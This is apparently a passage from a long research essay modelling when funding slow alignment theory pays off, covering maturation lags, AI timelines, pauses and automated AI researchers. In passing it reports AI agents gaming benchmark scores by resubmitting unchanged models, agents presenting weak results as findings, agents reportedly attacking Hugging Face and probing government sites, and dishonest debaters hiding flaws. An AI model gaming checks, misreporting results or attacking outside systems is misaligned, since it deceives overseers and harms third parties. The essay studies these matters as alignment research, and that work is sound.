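| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
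| Easy | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| Medium | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Hard | 35 | 8 | 5 |

Other passages give rates between 6 and 9 percent for the hard problem with later medians. The table shows that a harder problem calls for faster spending if AI will come soon, but more saving if it will come later. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. Small amounts of preparation achieve little on a hard problem, so a funder with enough time does better to let the money grow until it can pay for enough preparation to reach the steep part of the curve.

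Compared with spending 4 percent a year indefinitely, the best schedule raises the probability of success by 39 percent in relative terms for a problem of medium difficulty with a 2030 median, but by less than 2 percent for a hard problem with a 2050 median. Cook and Corlouer stress that the inputs are guesses and encourage readers to enter their own.

Cook and Corlouer also tested what happens if research becomes more expensive as it accumulates, because further progress depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve. This describes much of alignment theory. The best policy was then to spend faster than in the standard case. The same was true when research became cheaper as it accumulated. They did not explain the result for serial research.

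In both models, money becomes research without a fixed maturation lag, so closer deadlines favor faster spending. That advice fails for a theory that takes ten years to mature if the median timeline is so short that the theory will almost certainly be late. A funder who follows the 35 percent recommendation because timelines are short should therefore spend the money mainly on faster work. Both models also use timelines from when they were published. A 2030 median left about eight years in 2022 but leaves less than four in late 2026.

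### Early safety work during a takeoff

Gan's model of how a lab divides its computing power covers a much shorter period, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts. This takes 18 months if the lab goes at full speed. In the baseline, the lab gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. In the model, the monthly probability that humans permanently lose control of AI rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates.

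A regulator can move computing power from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff. If the regulator does this at a constant rate, the safety share rises to about 15 percent and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Moving most of the safety work to the beginning lowers the probability to 51 percent for the same loss of services. In the best schedule Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of the computing power, and its share falls back to 5 percent halfway through the growth in capability. If the full-speed probability of catastrophe is 25 percent, the early schedule reduces it to 14 percent.

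Safety work is better done early, partly because the knowledge it produces lowers the risk in every later month. Customers also lose less, because a given share of computing power is worth less to them while the total is small and the models are weaker. Gan proves that, under the baseline assumptions, the share of computing power spent on safety should fall relative to the customers' share whenever the regulator can freely adjust both.

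The order could reverse if AI progress made safety research much more productive, but productivity would have to more than triple during the takeoff. One argument for leaving work to later AI systems is that it will. In growth models by Jones and Aschenbrenner, which Gan discusses, society shifts resources towards safety as it becomes richer. Gan gets a different result partly by giving customer services the same weight at every date and assuming that the danger ends with the takeoff.

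The 75 percent starting figure comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes the results as consequences of such judgments rather than estimates. The assumed productivity of safety research is also based on that example, which puts the probability of catastrophe at 40 percent under a regime of safety cases, or structured arguments that a system is safe. Gan chose to model that regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff.

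The model supports early safety work in general more than it supports slow theory. Gan assumes that every month of research immediately makes AI somewhat safer, and that half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated computing power. But an unfinished proof may give no protection, and time and ideas limit theorists more than computing power does. A ten-year programme that began at the start of Gan's takeoff would finish more than eight years after the takeoff ended.

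Slowing capability research would give theorists only a little more time in this model. Even with the largest budget that Gan tests, the best schedules delay AI by at most 5.5 months. If the median deadline is five years away, a 5.5-month delay would raise the chance that the ten-year theory is ready in time from 25 to 27 percent.

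## How long does alignment theory take to mature, and how long is there?

The ten-year lag in the worked example is invented. Nobody appears to have measured how long alignment theory takes to become useful, but economists have studied the delay between academic research and its practical effects in other fields. Their estimates range from about four to thirty years, mostly because they define the start and end of the delay differently.

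### From academic research to practical use

Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, measured accumulated academic science and tested how well it explained productivity in manufacturing industries. Research took roughly 20 years to affect an industry's productivity. The lag was about 30 years for science that reached an industry through other industries, and about 10 years for academic technology. *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (2019), a study of suppliers to the physics laboratory CERN, gives the 10-year figure as the lag for computer science and engineering.

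Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, asked research executives at 76 large American firms which of their products and processes from 1975 to 1985 they could not have developed, or would have developed at least a year later, without recent academic research. On average, about seven years passed between the last research finding a firm needed and the first commercial use. The lag was about 0.4 years longer for each extra $1 billion in a firm's annual sales. Mansfield counted only research from the 15 years before each innovation, which rules out very long lags, but he notes that an earlier study by Gellman without that limit found an average of 7.2 years.

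Other researchers estimate the delay from patents, which cite the papers they build on. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) finds that patents citing research on human-computer interaction cite papers that are 10.5 years old on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 years. This probably overstates the time to first use, because a new patent can cite an old paper that other inventors used long before. Science|Business's *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) reports an average of 3.7 years from publication to citation in a patent application for projects funded by the European Research Council between 2007 and 2016. That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out citations that recent papers have yet to receive.

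Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, measure the delay from an earlier point, when the US Congress approves the money. They identified large postwar changes in the research budgets of five agencies and tracked productivity afterwards. After an increase in nondefense research funding, productivity rose gradually, and the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. They found little evidence that defense research had a lasting effect on productivity within 15 years.

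| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Academic research appears | Productivity rises in an industry | About 20 years |
| Mansfield | Last necessary finding | First commercial use | About 7 years |
| *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* | Paper appears | Patent cites it | 10.5 years |
| European Research Council projects | Paper appears | Patent application cites it | 3.7 years |
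| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Congress approves funding | Productivity has clearly risen | 8 to 15 years |

It is unclear whether lags are getting shorter. Mansfield later repeated his survey for 1986 to 1994 and found a significantly shorter lag, according to the summary in AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*. But patents in human-computer interaction and clean energy have come to rely on older papers.

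The closest field to alignment with data of this kind is "responsible AI", which covers topics such as fairness, privacy and explainability. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, studied 1,747 papers published from 2015 to 2022. The papers that had a practical impact took about one year to reach public code repositories and up to eight years to reach patents, which is about the longest lag their data could contain. Many of these papers describe methods that already run on a computer, so they can reach a repository much sooner than a theorem can.

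Mathematics is a better comparison for the most abstract alignment work, and its links to patents are relatively weak. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) traced citations between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers. Septiandri and colleagues report that this study found mathematics to be the field most remote from patents and computer science to be among the closest. In *Linking Science and Industry* (2025), mathematics papers were also less likely to be cited in patents than papers from the five other disciplines studied, although that analysis covers only ten years and could miss slow uses. Patent citations are also an imperfect measure of practical use, because inventors often rely on research they do not cite.

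### Which part of the lag do these studies measure?

The maturation lag is the time from the start of a line of theory to a result that is ready to exercise. Except for the study of government budgets, the studies above measure from a published finding, which is when that lag ends. They are therefore closer to measuring development time, which most of the calculations so far have set to zero.

Suppose a theory were finished today and took Mansfield's seven years to reach its first use. If the median deadline is five years away and the hazard rate is constant, the theory would be used before the deadline with probability 0.38. If it first needed ten years of research, the probability would fall to 0.09.

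Alignment may develop faster, partly because software needs no factory. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that science takes 20 years to reach frontier technology and another 54 years to spread around the world. The 54 years hardly matter for alignment, because only the few companies that build the most capable systems would have to adopt a new method.

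The studies also include only research that somebody eventually used. Leaving out failures matters less here because the option formula has a separate probability that the theory fails and applies the lag only if it succeeds. But a study with a short time window also leaves out the slowest successes, which makes research look faster than it is.

### Four lines of alignment theory

The alternative is to look at alignment theory itself. The four cases below are well known and differ in how abstract they are.

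In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge who could not check the answers alone. They used complexity theory to argue that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited abilities can settle very hard questions. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59 to 89 percent when debaters chose the pixels.

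Later experiments with human debaters showed that a dishonest debater could make an argument so long that an honest opponent could not locate the flaw. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that in a modified version of debate, an honest debater can win with a modest amount of computation even against a much more powerful liar. In 2025, they published another protocol aimed at the problem of hidden flaws. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with large language models by having judges answer questions about a story they could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 percent and of model judges from 48 to 76 percent.

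The mathematician Sumio Watanabe began to develop **singular learning theory** around 2000. It covers statistical models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are such models, and standard formulas for how well a model will generalise do not hold for them. Watanabe's theory replaces the number of parameters with the learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the settings near the best one perform almost as well. In 2023, Lau and colleagues published a practical way to estimate a local version of this coefficient for large networks. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues used such estimates to follow a small language model through training, and found distinct stages that matched changes in its behaviour.

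In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues published "Logical Induction", which describes what probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical claims it has not yet proved. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market. The prices are good if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. They proved that an algorithm can produce such prices, but their algorithm is far too slow for any real problem. Ten years later, nobody appears to have applied it to a trained AI system.

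**Heuristic explanations.** The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wants to estimate how often an AI system would behave catastrophically, even if the behaviour is too rare to show up in tests. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the underlying mathematical problem, which is to find a rule that estimates a quantity from an incomplete argument by assuming that things are unrelated until somebody shows a connection. In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. The methods closest to the theory did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, did better still.

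| Line of theory | First statement | First test on a language model | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 2018 | 2024 | 6 |
| Singular learning theory | About 2000 | 2024 | About 24 |
| Logical induction | 2016 | None known | More than 10 |
| Heuristic explanations | 2022 | 2024 | 2 |

The three completed lags average about 11 years, close to the invented figure of ten, but this agreement means very little. The average leaves out logical induction, which may never reach a test. The starting dates are also debatable. Watanabe was not working on alignment, and counting from when alignment researchers took up his theory shortens that lag to a year or two. Most importantly, a test on a small model is not exercise in the sense used here, and no developer is known to rely on any of the four to keep a deployed system safe.

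None of the four lines has reached exercise, which puts a rough limit on how fast such theory matures. Researchers have pursued them for a combined total of about 26 years, counting singular learning theory only from 2023. If each line had the same constant chance per year of reaching exercise, and the average lag were shorter than about nine years, the probability of seeing no successes in that time would be below 5 percent. The data are also compatible with an average lag of 30 years, or with theories that never mature. There are only four cases, picked because they are well known, so the calculation is only a reason to doubt claims that theory typically matures in two or three years.

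### Do more researchers shorten the lag?

If theory is slow, a funder could try to hire more theorists. This works well when researchers can divide the work, as in testing many existing models for the same fault, but badly when each step depends on the one before.

Suppose, as in a simple model that alignment researchers have discussed, that solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available. With enough staff, the whole project takes 25 years. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years makes success impossible, even if the faster AI progress somehow lets researchers finish all 900 person-years of parallel work. In the formula, a 25-year lag gives a 0.03 probability of finishing in time if the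 median time until dangerous AI arrives is five years, and 0.42 if it is 20 years.

The argument for such long sequences comes mostly from the history of mathematics and physics. Researchers often build a field around slightly wrong concepts, and it may take a new generation, trained on those concepts, to see the errors. If alignment needs several such revisions, talented people who join the field shortly before the deadline will be too late, even if there are many of them.

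Critics of this view doubt that alignment requires a comprehensive theory. A rough set of working techniques may be enough for AI systems of roughly human ability, and people can develop such techniques in parallel. Some critics also think that people reason badly without feedback from experiments, so a long chain of theory is likely to contain an error. The two sides therefore disagree as much about what a solution looks like as about how research works. Even if theorists are right that their own work must proceed in sequence, a funder could still be right to pay for something else.

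In the worked example, the benefit of hiring more researchers shrinks quickly. Suppose the theory takes ten years of work, of which six must be done in sequence and four can be divided among researchers.

| Number of researchers | Lag | Probability of being in time, five-year median |
|---|---|---|
| Original team | 10 years | 0.25 |
| Twice as many | 8 years | 0.33 |
| Ten times as many | 6.4 years | 0.41 |
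| Unlimited | 6 years | 0.44 |

The theory breaks even at 0.42, so even a team ten times as large would not quite make it worth its premium. This assumes the larger team costs no more in total because it finishes sooner.

If the delay comes from luck, because a theory needs one good idea that might come at any time, two independent teams will find it in half the time on average. With an exponential lag averaging ten years and a five-year median deadline, a second team raises the probability of finding it before the deadline from 0.42 to 0.59. Teams that share the same training and assumptions will gain less, because they are likely to get stuck on the same problems.

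New researchers also take time to train. Fieldhouse and Mertens find in *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains* that the number of new doctorates in science and engineering rises only seven or eight years after funding increases. A professor needs about that long to win a grant, recruit a student and see them through to a degree. A funder with a five-year median deadline would do better to recruit people who already have the necessary mathematics.

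### Why MIRI changed its strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that developed logical induction, worked on alignment theory for longer than almost any other organisation. In 2020, it reported that its main research programme of the previous few years had largely failed. In January 2024, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would prioritise policy and public communication over technical research.

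MIRI's leaders had concluded that alignment research, including their own, was very unlikely to succeed before AI became dangerous, so they wanted governments to agree on an international halt to the development of the most advanced systems. They also thought this had become more realistic because the public and politicians had begun to take AI risks seriously after the release of ChatGPT.

In the option model, MIRI decided that theory would mature too late, and switched from investing in theory (the premium) to trying to postpone the deadline (the expiry). Its judgement carries some weight because it goes against work to which its staff had given many years. But it is one organisation's opinion, and MIRI's leaders were already unusually pessimistic about how hard alignment is. The decision also does not imply that theory has no value, since slow theory would be worth much more if a halt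 succeeded.

### What the timeline forecasts date

Finding out whether MIRI was right about the deadline would require a forecast of the deadline itself, but the available forecasts are about other events.

| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, i.e. one system that passes a fixed set of tests, including a school exam and a video game | August 2028 |
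| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system, which must also pass a harder conversation test and assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

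Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and a group of forecasters with good track records, whose median date was 2047. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that this kind of AI exists. The 2050 date is conditional on that agreement, so including the other 20 percent would move the date by which the chance reaches 50 percent past 2050.

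Definitions account for much of the spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers, attributes the gap between 2047 and 2116 to the time it takes to deploy a technology throughout the economy. But the survey's instructions for both events were to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. The questions differed mainly in that one was about tasks and the other about occupations. A 69-year gap between the answers to such similar questions suggests that many respondents did not have a stable forecast.

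The forecast dates also change quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the AI Impacts date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart. The later survey is now three years old. Sarma and colleagues add that the field has no record of resolved forecasts to show whose method works, and that people with similar training disagree widely even when they look at the same data.

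The events in the table only approximate the deadline, which could come earlier or later. An AI system could be dangerous without being able to assemble a model car or do every human job, in which case the deadline would come before most of these events. But a system that passes the tests for "weakly general" AI might be easy to control, and developers could still apply a better method to its successors. The deadline also depends on deployment, because a capable system that its developer supervises closely may leave more time than a weaker one with access to critical infrastructure.

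Developers also need time to apply a solution, so the deadline can fall some years before the dangerous system is running. It could also fall after the forecast event, for example because the first such systems were weak. If the median time to the event is five years and the deadline comes two years after it, the ten-year theory would be in time with probability 0.33 instead of 0.25.

### The chance of being ready

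The forecasts are still useful for choosing a plausible range. From October 2026, the Metaculus date for the first general AI system is six years away, and the AI Impacts date for machines that outperform humans at every task is about 20 years away. The table uses a short forecast with a median of 5 years and a long one with a median of 20 years. It treats each as a forecast of the deadline and assumes a constant hazard rate. The last column averages the probabilities from the two forecasts, for a funder who gives them equal weight.

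| Maturation lag | Short forecast | Long forecast | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 10 years | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 20 years | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

With equal weight on the two forecasts, the ten-year theory in the worked example does slightly better than break-even, which requires a probability of 0.42. A five-year theory is worth its premium under either forecast, but a 20-year theory is worth it only under the long one.

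The lag and the forecast matter about equally. For the ten-year theory, replacing the short forecast with the long one raises the probability by 0.46. Under the short forecast, cutting the lag from 20 years to five raises it by 0.44. People publish far more forecasts of AI capabilities than estimates of how long a line of theory will take. Asking theorists for such estimates, and checking them a few years later, would be an easy way to improve the calculation.

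### What a slowdown buys

A pause in AI development gives theorists more time if they can keep working while the hazard rate is zero. For a theory that takes longer than the pause, a one-year pause has the same effect as finishing a year earlier. With a five-year median, the pause raises the probability that the ten-year theory is ready in time from 0.25 to (½)^(9/5) = 0.29. The relative increase, 15 percent, is the same for any theory that takes more than a year.

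| Median deadline | No pause | One-year pause | Three-year pause | Pause needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.78 | None |
| 5 years | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 3.7 years |
| 2.5 years | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 6.8 years |

Under a constant hazard rate, it does not matter when the pause happens, as long as it ends before the theory is finished. A pause in year eight removes as much risk from the ten-year period as one that starts today, provided that developers do pause if the deadline has not arrived by then. If the hazard rises as AI systems become more capable, a later pause is worth more because it removes a more dangerous year. Slowing AI progress, and with it the hazard, to half speed for two years is worth as much as a one-year pause.

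These figures assume that developers do not make up the lost time after the pause. If they use the pause to buy chips and plan larger training runs, they may catch up once it ends. If they recovered half of the lost year, the ten-year theory's probability would rise only to 0.27. A pause also gains less time when one company pauses and its competitors do not. If that company accounted for a third of the hazard, its one-year pause would have the same effect as a four-month pause by every company, and the probability would rise to 0.26.

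The pauses of 2026 have been much shorter and narrower than this. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Even if every developer in the world had stopped all work for two weeks, the probability that the ten-year theory is ready in time would have risen by only about 0.001. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause with no fixed end, with training to resume once the company was confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). The length of such a pause depends on how quickly engineers can fix specific faults, and a ten-year research programme gains little from a few weeks or months.

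Calls for a coordinated slowdown could matter more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies need to pace the frontier, but the only step either company committed to was admitting the evaluators. Admitting them delays nothing by itself, but they could provide the evidence for a later pause. President Trump has said that the United States will not slow down. With a five-year median deadline, a slowdown would have to delay dangerous AI by almost four years before the ten-year theory was worth its premium.

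## What is unfinished theory worth if AI systems take over the research?

A slowdown gives slow theory more time by delaying the deadline. AI systems might have a similar effect by shortening the maturation lag, if they can do research faster than people. The handoff is the point at which AI systems can do most alignment research themselves. After it, they may need only a few years to finish a theory that would take people decades, which would make the option more valuable. But they could also redo the early human work in months, which would make it less valuable to pay for that work now.

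### Early work as a head start

Suppose a theory needs 22 years of work at today's pace, AI systems take over the research in year 3, and the deadline is in year 5. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If people start now, they complete three years' work before the handoff, and AI systems then have two years to do the remaining 19 years' work.

| Speed after the handoff, compared with today | Years' work done by the deadline if people start now | Years' work done if nobody starts before the handoff | Is the theory ready? |
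|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 + 10 = 13 | 10 | No, in either case |
| 10 times | 3 + 20 = 23 | 20 | Only if people start now |
| 20 times | 3 + 40 = 43 | 40 | Yes, in both cases |

Starting now determines whether the work is finished in time only if AI systems work between about 9.5 and 11 times as fast as people do today. Slower systems could not finish the 19 years' work that people would leave them in two years, while faster ones could do all 22 years' work in that time without help. The range is narrow because systems this fast can quickly repeat what people did earlier. At ten times today's pace, they would redo three years of human work in less than four months.

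The result is less all-or-nothing when the deadline is uncertain. The next table uses the same year-3 handoff and tenfold speed-up, but gives the deadline a constant hazard rate with a five-year median.

| Theory | Handoff | Probability of being in time if work starts now | If work starts in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year | None | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Ten-year | Year 3 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 22-year | None | 0.05 | 0.03 |
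| 22-year | Year 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The handoff makes the 22-year theory more than ten times as likely to be ready in time, but a funder who waits until year 3 gets almost all of that gain. For the ten-year theory, the handoff cuts the benefit of starting now from 8.5 percentage points to 2.4.

The figures in the table also depend on AI systems speeding up alignment theory without speeding up the development of dangerous AI. If the hazard rate also rose tenfold at the handoff, the 22-year theory would face as much risk in its last 1.9 years as in 19 years at today's rate, and its chance of being finished in time would fall back to 0.05, the same as with no handoff.

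A funder does not know the speed-up in advance. With the same fixed dates, suppose the speed-up lies between 1 and 100, with every doubling equally likely. The theory is then ready in time with probability 0.51 if people start now and 0.48 if they don't. Since the option is worth 2.4 when the theory is in time, the head start is worth about 0.08. If the premium of 1 covers all 22 years' work at an even rate, the first three years cost 0.14. The head start alone therefore does not justify the cost of the early work, even if AI systems finish the theory for free. The case for early work must rest mainly on directing or improving what those systems do later.

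### Early work as a guide

Vladimir_Nesov (2025) makes the best-known version of that case in a short online post, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, arguing that all research changes the mix of directions that people understand well enough to hand over to AI systems. Even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could serve as a prompt. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to study.

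He adds that people can direct AI systems better along a line of research they already understand well. Making as much partial progress as possible in the years or months before AI progress speeds up can therefore be important, even on work that would take people decades to make practical. He applies this mainly to decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals. Research on the inner workings of language models is more likely to be useful soon anyway. Unlike the earlier reasons for funding slow theory, this argument does not require long timelines to be likely.

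The worked example shows how much guidance would be needed. Suppose that three years of early work make AI systems more likely to take up this theory after the handoff. The other inputs stay the same, so the early work costs 0.14.

| Chance that AI systems pursue the theory without early work | Chance with early work | Value of the early work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.16 |
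| 10% | 20% | 0.13 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.51 |

Unfinished theory covers its cost even if it only modestly influences which direction the AI systems choose. However, the table counts the theory's whole value as a gain, which assumes the AI systems would otherwise have done nothing useful. If they would have worked on something equally good, guiding them towards this theory gains nothing.

Early work could also improve the later research by ruling out dead ends. If three years of human work saved the AI systems ten years of work instead of three, it would decide the outcome for any speed-up between 6 and 11, which would be worth about 0.32.

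Guidance works only if somebody with access to capable AI systems follows it. In the comments on the post, Nikola Jurkovic argues that the leaders of AI companies will probably decide what their AI systems research, so theorists should make their work credible to those leaders. He also suggests that theorists prepare to supervise AI systems that do research and postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering is cheap.

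John Wentworth replies that company leaders will hardly matter, because no company is far ahead of the others and outside theorists can use AI on their own agendas as long as one company keeps selling access to a nearly leading model. He concludes that theorists should learn to use AI systems well as researchers. Lucas Teixeira objects that companies would turn most of their computing power to their own research once that research proved worthwhile, and that even fast alignment research is not enough unless it outpaces dangerous AI. Thane Ruthenis adds that companies may stop offering their best models to the public when those models become very useful for cyberattacks.

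### Objections to the guidance argument

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, thinks short timelines do devalue long-horizon research, probably by a factor of ten in practice. He accepts that an unfinished paper on decision theory would probably help a future AI researcher somewhat, but asks how much, and what other work it would displace. If powerful AI is only months or a few years away, time spent on deep theory leaves less for governance and for making existing models safer.

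He also doubts that current work in agent foundations is heading in the right direction. If it is fundamentally flawed, it could entrench bad ideas in later AI research, and it might be better to hand over less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about methods or verification. Finally, he suspects motivated reasoning, because people who have spent years on theory have an interest in an argument that keeps it relevant.

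The factor of ten is a guess. In the worked example, it would cut the option's value from 2.4 to 0.24, well below the premium of 1. An option worth 24 before the cut would still be worth 2.4. The objection therefore defeats the case for theory that was only slightly better than break-even, but someone who thinks a solution would be enormously valuable could accept the objection and still fund the work. They would also have to show that the same money or researchers could not achieve more elsewhere.

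Suspecting motivated reasoning is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not show which step is wrong. Flawed directions are a more serious worry because a confident but mistaken agenda could use up the short time between the handoff and the deadline. A commenter called Mis-Understandings offers a partial answer, which is that theorists should focus on how to verify an approach and whether it can work at all if AI assistance is coming soon. That favours doing the hardest part of a theory first, rather than the part easiest to publish.

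Another commenter, Haiku, rejects the whole plan, arguing that the AI systems people want as research assistants are misaligned and untrustworthy. This objection is weaker for proofs that a computer can check than for work that people have to judge, because it would not matter much who wrote a checked proof. An untrustworthy system could still choose assumptions that make the proof useless.

### What automated researchers can do so far

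The 2025 discussion was based on little evidence about what AI systems would be good at as researchers. In 2026, two experiments with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave very different results.

The more successful study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether AI agents could train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods and tested each one with about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. Their score depended jointly on three to five public tests, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

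On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven failures the researchers covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of search on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers $150.

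The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Both Chen and Kirchner were affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so an independent replication would be useful.

In one part of the study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no detectable difference. But both groups had read the same literature, so the experiment tested only whether an extra suggestion helps, which makes the result weaker evidence against the guidance argument than it first appears.

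Earlier human research seems to have strongly influenced the agents. When working on the tendency to agree with users, they based 98 percent of their methods on one published approach. In a single run without the literature survey, they closed 21 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29 percent in a run that had it. These results support Vladimir_Nesov's claim that existing research directs later AI work, and Charbel-Raphaël's fear that the most prominent approach will crowd out others, whether or not it is the best.

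More importantly, people had already turned each failure into a set of tests, so the agents always had a measure of progress. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, such as finding out what information a model has but does not report. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Such cheating is easy to recognise when there is a fixed score, but would be harder to spot in a theoretical argument.

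The other experiment had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. One of each paper's original authors, who had spent months on the question, then reviewed the agent's version as a conference submission.

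Both reviewers clearly rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but their research judgement was poor. They dropped promising hypotheses after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When an AI reviewer criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

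A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was run on one of the questions, and the result had nearly all the same faults. The sample is still only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

The agents could not judge which ideas deserved more time or what would count as an answer. Unfinished theory could supply some of that judgment by showing what people had tried and why it failed. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers deliberately gave no hints about promising paths. A direct test would give some agents the researchers' half-finished notes and others only the question. If the notes made little difference, the case for unfinished theory as guidance would be much weaker.

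### Do faster proofs help to find the right definitions?

AI systems have made their most striking progress in mathematics, the field closest to abstract alignment theory. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results followed one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of computation at the level of ChatGPT Pro.

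One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. In Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that a person who had proved this weaker version would immediately win a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. This result did not come from the standard procedure, so the three-hour average can't be used to estimate how long it took.

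Nobody has yet checked most of the results independently. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 solved problems with a proof that a computer can check. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have such a proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The company published only results it considered significant and did not identify the problems the model failed to solve, so the release does not show how likely the model is to solve a new problem.

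Even if most of the proofs hold up, they answer questions that people had already stated precisely. So do the results in OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which all concern long-standing open problems. Before the October release, Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, classed most AI results in mathematics as either counterexamples to statements people had tried to prove or new uses of known techniques. After OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem in September, 28 Fields medallists warned that using open problems to test AI models could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

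In alignment theory, stating the problem is often the hard part. To solve the shutdown problem, for example, theorists must define what it means for a system not to interfere with its shutdown button, either directly or through successors it builds. In logical induction, they had to decide what makes a reasoner's probabilities good before they could prove that an algorithm produces them. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions capture what people mean by safe. If a definition is poor, faster proofs could produce valid theorems about the wrong property.

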